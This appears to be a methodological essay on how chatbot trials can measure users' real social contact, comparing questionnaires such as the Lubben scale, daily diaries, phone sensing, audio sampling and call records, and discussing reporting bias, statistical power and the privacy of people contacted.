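A count of people treats a sister the same as a shop assistant, and a total of hours gives more weight to a dull office party than to a short call that cheered the user up. Researchers can ask who each person was and how the conversation felt, but this makes the survey longer. They also need data from more than one day for each participant, because a Saturday is a poor guide to a normal week. With a single day from each of 1,000 people, they could estimate the group's average reasonably well but would learn almost nothing about whether a given user had become more sociable.

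Daily tasks can be a burden. Fang and colleagues required a daily survey as well as a daily chat with ChatGPT. They excluded anyone who missed the task three days in a row within a week, among other criteria, and 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study. The low completion rate can't be attributed to the surveys alone, because the chats were also required. People who finish such a study may be unusually organized or have more free evenings than most, and either could affect how much they socialize.

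Daily questions about social life may also make people more sociable, because a user who has typed "0 people" three nights in a row might decide to call someone. If both groups get the same surveys, this doesn't bias the comparison in an obvious direction. But the surveys could still hide part of the chatbot's effect by prompting calls that the chatbot would otherwise have prompted.

Weekly questions are a less demanding compromise. *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on wellbeing and cognitive functioning* added four to the Lubben scale about how many contacts people had in the past week indoors, outdoors, by phone and over the internet, excluding those they lived with. The wording should specify whether "contacts" means people or calls, because a week of daily calls to a sister could count as one contact, which scores 1 point on the Lubben answer scale, or as seven, which scores 4.

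Researchers can also ask about change directly. *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Loneliness and Social Isolation* used the Lubben questions to ask what was usual for people, then asked whether each answer was now more, less or about the same. The user could report her extra calls this way. In a chatbot trial, though, asking this would risk a demand effect, in which users report the change they think the researchers expect.

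### What can change in four weeks?

| Method | What it counts | Recall period | Burden | How soon it can change | Does it capture quality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lubben scale, 6 items | Relatives and friends in touch, trusted or able to help | A month for contact; none stated for the rest | 5 to 10 minutes | About a month for new or revived contact; often longer for trust | Partly |
| Social Network Index | People and roles with contact every two weeks | Two weeks to six months | Several questions per role | Two weeks at best | No |
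| Name generator | Named confidants | Often six months | Grows with each name | Often months; sooner if follow-ups cover frequency | Yes, with follow-ups |
| Contact diary | People or conversations | One day | Daily entries | Days | Only if people rate each contact |
| Time-use survey | Hours spent with others | One day | A full account of the day | Days | Rarely |
| Experience sampling | People, time and feelings | Hours to a day | Short but frequent | Days | Yes, if asked |

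In a four-week trial, daily or weekly reports of contact should be the main measure. An unchanged score on the six-item Lubben scale at the end of the trial is weak evidence that the chatbot doesn't strengthen users' ties, because they could be phoning their families far more often without their scores rising.

A rise after four weeks is also hard to interpret. Four of the six questions are about whom the user could confide in or ask for help, so her score can rise because she thinks better of the people she already knows, as with the perceived-support questionnaire.

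Network counts become more useful over six months or a year, which is long enough for an acquaintance from a choir to become a friend or for a revived friendship to lapse. Nobody is likely to fill in a diary for a whole year, but researchers could ask for a week of daily reports at the start, middle and end. The daily reports would show whether contact had increased, and the Lubben scale or a list of names would show whether the user had more people to rely on.

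### The same questions under different names

Researchers describe the Lubben scale differently. Brandeis University calls it a measure of "social engagement", while the PhenX Toolkit files it under "Social Support". Boston College's *Description of the LSNS* says that it gauges isolation by measuring perceived support. *Impact of social isolation on grey matter structure and cognitive functions* calls what the scale measures "social isolation" and subtracts the score from 30, so that a higher number means more isolation.

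In one of the main trials on chatbots and social life, Fang and colleagues confusingly report the six-item Lubben scale as "socialization" and average the answers instead of adding them up. The starting average of 3.23 out of 5 is therefore equivalent to about 19 points out of 30, well above the cut-off for isolation.

Zhao and colleagues report an outcome called "social support" and cite the same 2006 paper by Lubben and colleagues. So both trials drew on the same scale, though the wording may differ, and we can't check because the main text of the 2026 paper doesn't include the questions. A fall in "socialization" in one trial and a rise in "social support" in the other would be changes in roughly the same thing.

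Instead of asking about contact at least once a month, Fang and colleagues asked how many relatives and friends people had seen or heard from "at least once since last week". They also told people to include friends online. The shorter period makes the scale more sensitive. The user's sister would count in only about one week in four if they spoke monthly, but every week if they spoke daily. The shorter period also adds noise, because the score can vary from week to week even when the relationship hasn't changed.

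Even with this wording, the daily calls would have a small effect. If every participant had started phoning a sister every day, the answer to one of the six questions would have risen by at most one point, and the average of the six by at most 0.17, or about 0.18 SD in this trial.

The name "socialization" is also misleading, because only two of the six questions are about contact. The average could fall because people saw fewer friends that week, or because they felt less able to confide in friends they saw as often as before. "Social support" is a better label, although the scale counts supportive people rather than rating how supported someone feels.

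In the 2026 trial, Zhao and colleagues separately measured in-person interactions, people met each day and time spent socializing. These figures are the trial's better evidence about contact itself.

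## What can phones and calendars show about real contact?

Diaries and daily surveys work only if people keep filling them in. Passive signals, such as call logs or nearby Bluetooth devices, are data that a device records without input from its owner, so a phone can collect them for months with little effort. But none of these signals records contact directly, so researchers have to infer it.

### A dinner and a helpline

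Suppose a user has dinner with three friends in a busy restaurant from 7 to 10 pm. They arranged it in person, with no calls or calendar entries. The next day, she spends half an hour at home on the phone to her bank's helpline.

| Signal | Dinner with three friends | Call to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Call log | Nothing | One 30-minute outgoing call |
| Bluetooth | Dozens of devices, mostly strangers' | Her own devices and perhaps a neighbour's |
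| Location | Three hours at a restaurant | At home |
| Speech detection | Up to three hours of conversation | Up to half an hour of conversation |
| Short audio samples | About 14 clips, with friends talking | Two or three clips about her account |
| Calendar | Nothing | Nothing |

Suppose a user spends 30 minutes on the phone with her bank and has dinner with friends. A researcher who measured contact in minutes of phone calls would count the bank call and miss the dinner. Bluetooth is better at detecting the dinner, but it can't distinguish her friends from the people at the next table without more information.

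### Call and message logs

A call log lists the number, direction, start time and length of each call. To measure contact, researchers remove missed calls and count the calls, minutes and different people for each day or week. They should count outgoing calls separately, because a chatbot that encourages users to reach out should affect those first. Text logs work in much the same way, with counts of messages instead of minutes.

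Researchers can easily exclude calls with a bank, for example, if they know which numbers belong to the user's friends and family. Doryab, Villalba and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Behavioral Phenotypes of Loneliness and Social Isolation with Passive Sensing*, asked students for the numbers of the relatives and friends they contacted most. The researchers suggest that gaps in their call data may be partly due to students making many of their calls to people who weren't on those lists. A list made at the start of a chatbot trial would also leave out friends made during it, so researchers should ask users to update the list at the end.

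A call to the right number can still be a false positive, because the log may show a 40-second call when the user only left her sister a voicemail. False negatives are probably the bigger problem. *Turnover in close friendships*, which used three years of mobile phone records, notes that such records leave out landline calls, social media and conversations in person.

Calls can also be a poor guide to how long people spend together. Calabrese, Smoreda and colleagues studied a year of records from over a million customers of a European phone company and found signs that people often call each other just before they meet (*Interplay between Telecommunications and Face-to-Face Interactions*, 2011). A three-hour visit could therefore appear in the records only as a one-minute call made on arrival.

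People can spend longer on calls while meeting less in person. In *GLOBEM Dataset*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tracked American students for ten weeks a year from 2018 to 2021. In the two pandemic years, students' phone calls were longer, but they visited fewer places and their phones detected fewer Bluetooth signs of other people nearby. Someone with only the call logs might have concluded that the students had become more sociable.

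### Bluetooth proximity

Bluetooth is the most direct passive measure of being near someone. A research app scans for devices within about 5 to 10 metres, usually every five or ten minutes, and saves each device's address. If a friend's phone appears in 30 scans taken five minutes apart, the two were near each other for about two and a half hours.

In the best-known early test, Eagle and Pentland (2005) gave Nokia phones to 100 students and staff at MIT. *Reality Mining* covers roughly the first six months of data. They trained a model that used proximity, location and time of day to identify colleagues, friends outside work and members of a person's circle of friends. They report over 90% accuracy across about 2,000 possible pairs of people.

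A model can score high accuracy at identifying friends from phone data without detecting any friendships, because most pairs of people aren't friends. In a group of 60 people at one lab, there were 75 friendships among 1,770 possible pairs. A model that labelled every pair "not friends" would have been correct for about 96% of them.

The averages for the same group are more informative. Friends spent 72 minutes a day near each other, about eight times the 9.5 minutes for other pairs. On Saturday nights, friends averaged 7.3 minutes together, more than 30 times the 0.2 minutes for other pairs. An hour together at a bar is better evidence of friendship than an hour in the same office, so a chatbot trial should probably count evenings and weekends separately.

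Bluetooth signals pass through some walls, so the app can record a neighbour as company. Scans five minutes apart can miss a short chat in a corridor. Eagle and Pentland found that a scan failed to detect a nearby phone 1–3% of the time, but this mattered little when both people's phones were scanning.

Participants' habits caused more problems with the phone data. A fifth of them regularly switched their phones off, most often to sleep, and 30% said they forgot their phone about once a week. Eagle and Pentland built a classifier to find the days when someone had left their phone behind. In a test against participants' diaries, it found the day the phone was forgotten but also flagged a day when the user was at home sick. Isolated people may spend many days at home with an idle phone, so a researcher who deletes the flagged days will make them look more sociable than they are.

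Phones also detect many more devices than their owners have companions. In *Measuring Large-Scale Social Networks with High Resolution*, a Danish study of students, phones detected 153,208 different devices in about a year. According to the paper, people within 10 metres of each other may not be interacting, and people further apart may be.

Researchers have two main ways to remove strangers:

- **Repetition.** Doryab and colleagues scored each device by how many days it appeared and how often it appeared on those days. They then grouped devices into the student's own, those of people such as roommates or partners, and everyone else's. A neighbour's television that shows up every night could end up in the roommate group, while an old friend who visits once could end up with the strangers.
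- **Signal strength.** Sekara and Lehmann (2014), in *The Strength of Friendship Ties in Proximity Sensor Data*, found that pairs of people whose phones picked each other up only weakly were less likely to be near each other again later, and less likely to be friends online. Dropping weak signals removes many passers-by, but it can also remove a friend whose phone is in a bag.

Both methods work best when phones are easy to recognize. Participants in the Danish study kept their phones in "visible" mode, but modern phones aren't normally visible to every scan, and the addresses they broadcast change about every 15 minutes. One friend's phone could show up as a dozen different devices over a three-hour dinner, and the app wouldn't recognize any of them the following week.

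The usual solution is for both people to run the study's app. This suits a campus study, because many of the participants know each other. *Interaction data from the Copenhagen Networks Study* (Sapiezynski, Stopczynski and colleagues, 2019), for example, describes four weeks of data on more than 700 students. Most users of a given chatbot have never met, so researchers would have to recruit the users' friends too to measure their contact this way.

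### Location

Raw location data are a list of coordinates and times. Doryab and colleagues first separated samples taken while a student was moving from those taken while she was still. They grouped the still ones into places and assumed that the place she visited most between midnight and 6 am was her home. It is then easy to calculate the hours she spent at home, the number of places she visited and how far she travelled.

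None of these is a measure of contact. In location data, a user who goes to the cinema alone looks more sociable than one who has friends round. If a chatbot got a user to take more walks, she would also look more sociable, even if she walked alone.

Comparing two people's locations is more useful. In the European phone records, Calabrese and colleagues found that close to 70% of pairs who called each other at least monthly had also been at the same cell tower at the same time. But Eagle and Pentland note that a phone can detect a tower several miles away, so two people who share one may be in different buildings or even neighbourhoods. GPS is more precise outdoors but much less reliable indoors, where most dinners take place. Comparing locations also requires data from both people, as Bluetooth does.

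### Detecting speech

A phone's microphone can pick up conversations that leave no other trace. *StudentLife* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) tracked 48 students at Dartmouth College for ten weeks. Its app used one model to detect speech and another to detect conversation. It then counted each day's conversations and measured their length, without storing any of the words.

The app could detect only that a student was "around conversation", not whether she was taking part, so someone reading alone in a noisy café could appear to be socializing. Wang and colleagues used students' locations to exclude lectures, but they couldn't separate socializing from group study. The app also missed conversations when the phone wasn't nearby, and 37 of the 48 students were carrying it as a second phone.

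Doryab and colleagues used an even looser definition. They counted a student as social if she spent at least 20 minutes in a residential building or green space and the microphone detected voices or noise for at least 80% of that time. A student playing loud music alone in her room could count as social.

Chatbots that talk create a new false positive for speech detectors. If a user spends an hour a night speaking to a chatbot, a detector could record an extra hour of conversation. In a trial, this would make the chatbot appear to have increased human contact even if it had replaced some. Researchers could subtract the times when voice mode was on if they had the chatbot's logs.

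### Short audio samples

The Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR), developed by the psychologist Matthias Mehl and colleagues, can distinguish many of these cases. It records short clips through the day, typically 30 seconds about every 12 minutes. Researchers listen to the clips and note whether the participant is talking, to whom and about what. They can usually tell a conversation with a sister from a call to a bank or the sound of a television, even when they can hear only the participant's side of a phone call.

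The EAR often misses short conversations because it records only brief samples. With a 30-second clip every 12.5 minutes, it catches part of a ten-minute call about five times in six, but part of a two-minute chat only about one time in five. If a user starts calling her sister for ten minutes every day, the calls will appear in five or six clips a week. This is enough to estimate an average across a large group, but it is a noisy measure for one person.

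The EAR also takes a lot of work. A 16-hour day produces about 77 clips, so a week of recordings from 200 participants produces over 100,000. Researchers would probably use the EAR for a few days at the start and end of a trial, or with a small group to check how well another measure works. Recording other people's voices also raises consent questions that counting calls mostly avoids.

### Calendar entries

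Calendars record plans, so researchers estimating contact from them would have to check whether the events took place. They would first have to remove reminders, public holidays and blocks of time such as "gym", then keep the entries that name or invite another person.

In *The calendar as a sensor*, Lovett, O'Neill and colleagues (2010) tested how well shared office calendars matched real events. The match was poor in their field study because reminders and similar entries hid the genuine events. They tried to improve it by adding data from social networks and people's locations. If two people's calendars list a meeting at noon and both their phones are in the same building then, the meeting probably happened.

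Calendars are a relatively good record of contact in offices, because people use them to book rooms and invite colleagues. Friends often arrange dinner by text or in person, as the user in the example did. Her calendar could be empty in a week when she saw friends every night, or it could still include a lunch that was cancelled.

Calendars are especially risky for judging a chatbot that can edit them. If it adds "coffee with Ana" after a conversation, the number of social entries rises before anyone has contacted Ana. Calendars may be most useful for timing surveys, such as asking on Thursday evening whether that day's coffee happened.

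### Predicting loneliness is a different task

Many studies that collect these signals use them to predict a questionnaire score, such as one for loneliness, rather than to measure contact. A 2022 review, *Loneliness and Social Isolation Detection Using Passive Sensing Techniques*, describes two main approaches, one based on phones and wearables and the other on sensors in people's homes.

Doryab and colleagues tracked 160 first-year students for 16 weeks using their phones and a Fitbit. They calculated 77,805 features from the data, such as the number of times a student unlocked her phone on weekend mornings, and trained models to predict whether a student would score above 40 on the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale at the end of the semester. The best model was right 80.2% of the time, compared with 56.9% for guessing that everyone was lonely.

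That figure is probably too optimistic. The researchers tried 120 combinations of sensors and reported the best, which can overstate how well a model would work on new students. With all seven types of data, the model was 74.1% accurate. When they used a more standard method to choose features, accuracy fell to 56.7%, no better than guessing.

They also report 88.4% accuracy in detecting whether students had moved between the lonely and non-lonely groups, compared with 69.3% for guessing that nobody had. But they say elsewhere that only 13 students moved. Even if all 13 were among the roughly 110 students with usable data, guessing that nobody had moved would have been right about 88% of the time. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the 88.4% figure is not good evidence that phones can detect changes in loneliness.

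Such models also don't transfer well to new people. Xu and colleagues tested 18 algorithms on their four years of data from 497 people. The target was symptoms of depression, not loneliness, but the sensors and methods were similar. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the share of people with symptoms and the share of people without symptoms that a model identifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5.

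The best algorithm scored 0.691 when it was trained and tested on the same students in the same year, but 0.502 when it was trained on three years and tested on the fourth. The score for an algorithm from a team that included Doryab and most of her co-authors fell from 0.649 to 0.536. No algorithm scored above 0.573 in any test across years, and that score was for students who had taken part in more than one year.

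*Harnessing Digital Phenotyping for Early Self-Detection of Psychological Distress* (2025) cites an earlier review of studies of college students, about half of which collected call or text data. The 2025 paper describes Bluetooth and microphones as promising and repeats the earlier review's call for standard methods and larger samples.

Even a model that predicted loneliness perfectly would only reproduce the questionnaire score, so it couldn't show whether a chatbot had led users to more contact with other people or replaced that contact. The model might also stop working once people had a chatbot. If it was trained on students who stayed in on weekend evenings when they were lonely, it would label a user lonely when she stayed in to talk to a companion app, even if she felt fine.

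A signal can be useful for measuring contact even if it doesn't predict loneliness. In the study by Doryab and colleagues, detailed Bluetooth data predicted loneliness with 55.6% accuracy, slightly worse than guessing. In *StudentLife*, Wang and colleagues found that students who moved around less were lonelier, but found no link between loneliness and time around conversation. People with wide networks can still be lonely (*Unmasking Nuances Affecting Loneliness*, 2025).

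Researchers should test a phone or calendar measure of contact by checking what share of real meetings and calls it detects, and what share of those it detects actually happened. Showing that the measure predicts UCLA loneliness scores doesn't establish either one.

### What can researchers still collect?

Much of the best-known research comes from a time when phones were easier to study. In *Reality Mining*, voice calls made up about 81% of the communication on participants' phones and text messages 5%, so a call log captured most of it. Today, many people call family through apps such as WhatsApp, and a call log may miss those calls.

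Phone makers have also restricted access to the logs. Apple doesn't let ordinary apps read an iPhone's call history or text messages. Approved studies can use Apple's SensorKit, which can provide totals of calls and messages but not whom the user contacted. Since 2019, Google Play has mostly allowed only a user's main phone or messaging app to read call and text logs. Researchers can sometimes get around this by installing an Android app directly, but such a trial would leave out iPhone users.

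Text logs also miss messages sent through WhatsApp or Signal, because these apps keep their own records, which other apps can't normally open. If a user and her sister switch from texting to WhatsApp, the text log will look as if they have stopped talking.

Data donation avoids some of these limits. The user downloads her records from a service, or exports a chat, and gives researchers a copy. Ideally, software on her device first replaces the names with codes and deletes the text of the messages, leaving only the sender, time and length of each one. She can then check the file before she sends it.

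Donated records can go back months before the study started, so researchers can see how often a user messaged, say, her sister before she had the chatbot. If she also donates her chatbot history, they can check whether she messaged her sister soon after the chatbot suggested it. That check would still need a comparison group.

The main weakness of data donation is that people choose what to donate. Some will refuse, and others will leave out embarrassing chats or will have already deleted some. The records also won't show a dinner that nobody arranged by message, and they involve other people, who haven't agreed to take part.

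For most chatbot trials, donated message records and call totals are probably the most practical passive measures. Short daily surveys can cover contact in person. Bluetooth is worth adding if participants' friends are willing to install the app.

A trial can still compare groups fairly when its records miss some contact, as long as they capture the same share in each group. If they capture a third of everyone's contact, a true gain of three conversations a week will look like a gain of one, but the chatbot group will still show more contact. The comparison becomes biased if the chatbot changes the share that is captured. For instance, people who talk to a chatbot all day may keep their phones closer and better charged, so the phones would detect more of the time they already spent with others.

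## How far apart are what people report and what records show?

Records of calls and messages miss a lot of contact, but people's own reports are unreliable too. Studies that compare the two usually find only a moderate match. How much this matters for a chatbot trial depends on whether people with the chatbot make the same reporting mistakes as people without it.

### Naming the people you talked to

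In 1975, the anthropologist H. Russell Bernard and the mathematician Peter Killworth began a series of experiments on whether people know whom they talk to. Bernard and Killworth, later joined by Lee Sailer, recorded who communicated with whom among deaf teletype users, ham radio operators, office workers and members of a fraternity, and compared the records with what people reported.

The most thorough of these experiments, described in Bernard, Killworth and Sailer's *Informant Accuracy in Social Network Data V*, used an early computer messaging system that recorded every private message. When the 57 paid volunteers logged in, the computer asked them to list the people they had exchanged messages with during a certain period, such as the past week or a single day a month earlier.

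On average, participants named 2.5 people but had been in touch with 6.0 during the period they were asked about. About 30% of the people they named had not been in contact with them in that period, and they left out 66% of those who had. They were wrong about whom they had been in touch with most more than half the time. Their recall of recent periods was only slightly better. They identified their top contact correctly in 20 of the 35 interviews held within 20 minutes of their last session.

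*The Problem of Informant Accuracy* (Bernard, Killworth and colleagues, 1984) reviewed these experiments and research on topics such as health and voting. It concluded that about half of what people report is "probably incorrect in some way".

That figure is probably too pessimistic for a chatbot trial. A one-line message from a colleague is easier to forget than dinner with a sister, and few trials would ask about a single day two months ago. People also did better when they only had to say how much they talked. In a study of 20 regulars at a Manhattan doughnut shop, the number of conversations people reported correlated at 0.69 with the number that researchers observed. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.)

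One finding was that asking people whom they liked produced about the same answers as asking whom they talked to. So if a chatbot makes a user feel warmer towards her sister, she might report more contact with her even if they talk no more often than before.

*Predicting informant accuracy from patterns of recall among individuals* reanalysed the same data to see whether people's answers could reveal who was more accurate. Bernard and colleagues considered this line of work promising but pointed out that it can't establish how accurate anyone is without a record for comparison.

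### Calls, screen time and conversation

People can misreport their phone calls even when they keep a diary. In a British Post Office study that Bernard and colleagues describe, 2,000 customers wrote down their calls for two weeks, and telephone exchanges monitored 354 of them. Even with calls grouped into broad bands such as 1–5 and 6–10, only 71% of diaries fell into the right band. People who made few calls tended to report too many, and those who made many tended to report too few. If the same happened in a trial, a user who went from a few calls to many would report a smaller increase than the real one.

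*Measuring mobile phone use* (Boase and Ling, 2013) compared a survey of Norwegian adults with phone companies' records of their calls and texts. The correlations between the two ranged from 0.35 to 0.74 among 426 people, according to *Overestimating or underestimating communication findings* (Wu-Ouyang and Chan, 2022). Answers about how often people used their phones correlated more strongly with the records than answers about their use the day before. This is a drawback for trials that rely on daily surveys, although averaging many daily answers should help.

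The largest body of evidence is about screen time and other media use. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies...* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 66 comparisons of reported and logged use from 44 studies, most of them about phones. The average correlation was 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.42), so reported use explained only about 14% of the variation in logged use.

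The errors had no consistent direction. Parry and colleagues also compared the average report with the average log in 49 cases. The two were within 5% of each other in only three cases, and the report was too high in 23 and too low in 23. So researchers can't correct reports by, say, adding 20% to everyone's answer.

People's estimates can be fairly accurate on average even when they correlate only moderately with records. Wu-Ouyang and Chan asked 777 young adults in China to estimate their daily phone use and then look it up on their phones. The estimates averaged 6.6 hours and the logged figures 7.3 hours, but the correlation between them was only 0.57. A trial compares the averages of two groups, so even many individual errors may not distort the comparison if they are similar in both groups.

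Contact with people may be easier to report than screen time, which is made up of dozens of glances a day. Studies that sample audio from people's days offer some support for this. *Assessing language background and experiences among heritage bilinguals* cites one in which participants judged fairly accurately how much they talked to others. But it also cites a comparison of Americans and Mexicans in which self-ratings of talkativeness were not equally valid in the two groups, and comparing groups' averages can be badly misleading when that happens.

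### Did people who gave up AI keep using it less?

Reports and records of chatbot use may have differed in a 2026 trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which the treatment group gave up AI assistants for two weeks. Two weeks after the trial, this group reported spending less time on AI than the one-day control group, a difference of 0.43 SD (p < 0.001). In the ChatGPT usage data that some participants shared, the difference was only 0.11 SD and not significant (p = 0.80).

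One explanation is that different people supplied the two kinds of data. Of the 442 people who completed the follow-up survey, 326 shared their data, and people who had gone back to heavy use may have been either more or less willing to share than others. But this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If both figures use the same units, the difference between groups among the 116 people who didn't share would have to be about 1.3 SD to bring the overall average to 0.43.

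Participants reported their use of AI in general, while the data covered only ChatGPT. They could have cut back on other assistants without the data showing it, although everyone in the trial had said that ChatGPT was their main one.

The logs and reports may also be consistent with each other. With 326 people, a difference of 0.11 SD would normally give a p-value of about 0.3, not 0.8. Zhao and colleagues log-transformed the usage data before testing it, so the 0.11 may not be in the same units as the self-reported figure. If the 0.11 and the p-value are both right, the estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 1.0 SD to a rise of about 0.8 SD, which includes the fall of 0.43 that people reported. One of the adjusted p-values for the usage data is also lower than the unadjusted one, which shouldn't be possible, so the printed results probably contain at least one error.

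The remaining explanation is that the treatment group understated their AI use. They had just been paid $80 to avoid AI for two weeks, and some may have felt they should have changed, or believed they had. Zhao and colleagues gave the control group a one-day break partly to reduce demand effects, but being paid $5.71 for a day without AI probably creates less pressure to report a lasting change. Zhao and colleagues describe the result as a lasting shift in participants' "perceptions of AI use", with a smaller, non-significant fall in the usage data.

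These results can't show which explanation is right. A useful first step would be to compare reported and logged ChatGPT use among the same 326 people. This comparison matters because the trial's findings about people's social lives are also self-reported, and all are smaller than the 0.32 SD gap between the two figures for AI use.

### Random error makes a real effect harder to find

Suppose the number of conversations people have each week has an SD of 5, and a chatbot adds one conversation a week on average. The true effect is then 1 ÷ 5 = 0.20 SD.

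Now suppose people misremember at random, and these mistakes account for half the variance in their reports. The other half reflects real differences between people, so the reports have a reliability of 0.50. The mistakes double the variance, which raises the SD from 5 to about 7.1. The average gain is still one conversation because the mistakes cancel out, but in SD units it falls to 1 ÷ 7.1 = 0.14.

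A reliability of 0.50 also doubles the required sample. A simple two-group trial would need 785 people per group, compared with 393 under perfect measurement, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

A reliability of 0.50 corresponds to a correlation of 0.71 between reports and the truth, which is better than most of the studies above found. This is how a true effect of 0.20 SD would look at other levels of accuracy, if all the error were random and the records were perfect:

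| Correlation between reports and truth | Apparent effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.20 SD | 393 |
| 0.71 (reliability 0.50) | 0.14 SD | 785 |
| 0.57 (phone time, Wu-Ouyang and Chan) | 0.11 SD | About 1,210 |
| 0.38 (media use, Parry and colleagues) | 0.08 SD | About 2,720 |

With 200 people per group, a trial would have only about an even chance of detecting this effect with perfect measurement, and would probably miss it at the other three levels. Researchers can improve the odds by asking users more often. Averaging four equally noisy reports raises reliability from 0.50 to 0.80 if the errors are independent, but it won't correct an error that a user repeats in every report, such as forgetting to count texts.

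### Differential error can create an effect from nothing

If the chatbot has no effect on contact, but its users overstate their contact by 0.10 SD and the control group doesn't, the trial will tend to show a false benefit of 0.10 SD. In the example above, that is one extra conversation every two weeks.

A larger sample makes the wrong answer look more certain. With 100 people per group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.18 to 0.38, and a sensible reader would draw no conclusion. With 10,000 per group, it would run from 0.07 to 0.13, which would look like solid evidence of an effect even though the chatbot had changed nobody's social life.

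The problem arises only when the error is related to what the researchers are comparing. Parry and colleagues could not determine whether errors in reported media use are mostly random, but there are signs that some aren't. *No Such Effect* (Kobayashi and Boase, 2012) compared reports and logs from 310 Android users in Japan. Wu-Ouyang and Chan note that that study's link between phone use and civic engagement was stronger in the reports than in the logs, whereas purely random error would have weakened it.

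A chatbot that urges people to contact their friends can cause differential error in several ways, most obviously through the demand effect. A user who has been told for a month to call her sister knows what answer the researchers want. She may also like the chatbot and want it to do well.

Reports can differ from records even when nobody lies, since people tend to misremember in a flattering direction. Bernard and colleagues cite a check of survey answers against American voting records from 1976. Of 736 people who had neither registered nor voted, 217 (29%) said they had voted, while only 27 (2%) of the 1,417 people who had voted said they hadn't. A chatbot that praises users for calling their friends could make calling feel more like voting, something that a good person would have done.

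The chatbot could also improve users' recall by asking them every evening whom they spoke to that day, so that they forget fewer people when the researchers ask the same question. In the messaging experiment, people forgot about two-thirds of their contacts, so reported contact could rise a lot through better recall alone. *Dispositional mindfulness in daily life* raises a similar concern that mindfulness may affect how accurately people report their own behaviour.

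Users could also understate their contact. A user who has started to care about her friendships might apply a stricter standard and stop counting a quick chat by the lift. But overstatement seems more likely to me when the chatbot openly encourages contact.

### Can researchers prevent it?

The simplest remedy is to hide the purpose of the study. Researchers could describe it as a study of daily routines and place the questions about social contact among questions about sleep and exercise. This may work for the first survey, but participants can tell the purpose as soon as the chatbot suggests calling a friend. Researchers are also limited in what they can hide from people who are consenting to a trial.

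A better study would give the control group a chatbot that encourages something else, such as walking. Both groups would then feel some pressure to report doing what their chatbot encouraged. Phones count steps, so researchers could also check how much the control group overstates its walking. That would give a rough idea of how much the other group might be overstating its calls.

Researchers could also ask users' friends. In *This Examined Life*, 80 students nominated a parent, a close friend and, where possible, a romantic partner to rate how often the students did everyday things such as talking and laughing. Of those nominated, 182 responded. A friend who has never used the chatbot has less reason to exaggerate than the user does, especially without knowing which study group the user is in.

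But friends forget things too. In a study that Bernard and colleagues describe, both partners in a marriage recorded one partner's daily experiences, and their records matched only 31% of the time. Friends' random mistakes would mostly cancel out between groups, so their reports can still help with averages. The bigger problem is that the loneliest users, whom it is most important for a chatbot like this to help, may have nobody to nominate.

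The most direct way to check whether chatbot users and the control group misreport differently is to collect records from some participants in each group and compare them with what those participants reported. If both groups overstate their calls by two a week, comparing their reports is probably fair. If only the chatbot users overstate their calls, researchers can estimate the bias and subtract it.

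If reports and records correlate at 0.57 and vary by similar amounts, comparing the two for 200 people per group would estimate the bias only to within about 0.18 SD either way. Narrowing that to 0.10 SD would take about 660 people per group, and researchers who need that many might as well ask everyone for records.

Many people will refuse to share records of their phone use. Wu-Ouyang and Chan cite an earlier study in which only about 12% of people complied with a request to upload screenshots of theirs. Wu-Ouyang and Chan asked people to type in the figures instead, but got usable data from only 777 of 1,821, partly because some failed an attention check. Researchers should choose the subsample at random and report how many people in each group refused, because volunteers may differ from everyone else in the habits being measured.

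For a trial of a chatbot that urges users to contact other people, I would rank records as the best safeguard, the walking chatbot second and friends' reports third. Hiding the trial's purpose is still worth doing because it takes little effort, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard.

### Is the report wrong when it doesn't match the record?

A gap between what someone reports and what the records show doesn't necessarily mean the report is wrong. Suppose a user says that she and her sister talked a lot this week, but her phone shows only one four-minute call. That call may have been the first time in years that they discussed their father's death. They may also have met for lunch, which the phone wouldn't show. Parry and colleagues note that in studies of media use, poor agreement shows that at least one measure may not be capturing what it is meant to, but not which one. Logs can, for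 instance, count an app running in the background as active use.

Even the mistakes in the messaging experiment may be useful. Some participants explained that when they couldn't remember a particular day, they named the people they usually talked to. Although unreliable for a single day, such answers are quite a good indication of who matters in someone's life.

Bernard and colleagues rejected this defence. They argued that researchers who want to know how people perceive their behaviour should say so and study perception, instead of presenting the answers as facts about behaviour. This seems right, and it applies to chatbot companies too. If a company claims that its users call their friends more often, it should accept call records as evidence against the claim. It can reasonably dismiss those records as irrelevant if it claims instead that users have better conversations with their friends,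 but then it depends entirely on what users report, and a chatbot that keeps telling people how much their friendships matter could bias those reports too.

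## What does measuring contact cost in privacy?

Call records are the best check on whether users overstate their contact with other people, but each record describes two people, and usually only one of them has agreed to be studied. Most health data doesn't raise this problem. A step count, for example, describes only the person wearing the tracker.

### The person at the other end

Suppose a user in a chatbot trial talks often to her sister Mia, who is getting divorced and has told almost nobody. A call log gives researchers Mia's number and shows when the two talked and for how long. A calendar entry such as "drive Mia to solicitor" reveals more about Mia than about the user. An exported chat contains Mia's messages unless software deletes the text first. Audio clips can include her voice and those of strangers at the next table.

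The chatbot's own logs have the same problem. If a user asks how to support her sister, the company already has whatever she wrote about her sister, and so does any researcher who reads the logs to see whether the chatbot suggested a call. Questionnaires are much less intrusive. On the Lubben scale, people report how many friends they could call on for help, but not who those friends are.

Measuring contact can involve many people outside the trial. In Stanford's MetaPhone project, volunteers let an app read their phone logs. According to Web Policy's *MetaPhone the sensitivity of telephone metadata* (2014), 546 participants had contacted 33,688 different numbers, or about 62 each. At that rate, a trial with 800 users would collect nearly 50,000 numbers. Some would belong to businesses, but many would belong to people who have never heard of the trial.

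Asking all of a user's contacts for consent isn't realistic. The user would have to tell dozens of people, perhaps including her boss, that she uses a chatbot for emotional support. The requests would also spoil the measurement, because asking an old friend for consent is itself a way of getting back in touch.

### What a list of calls gives away

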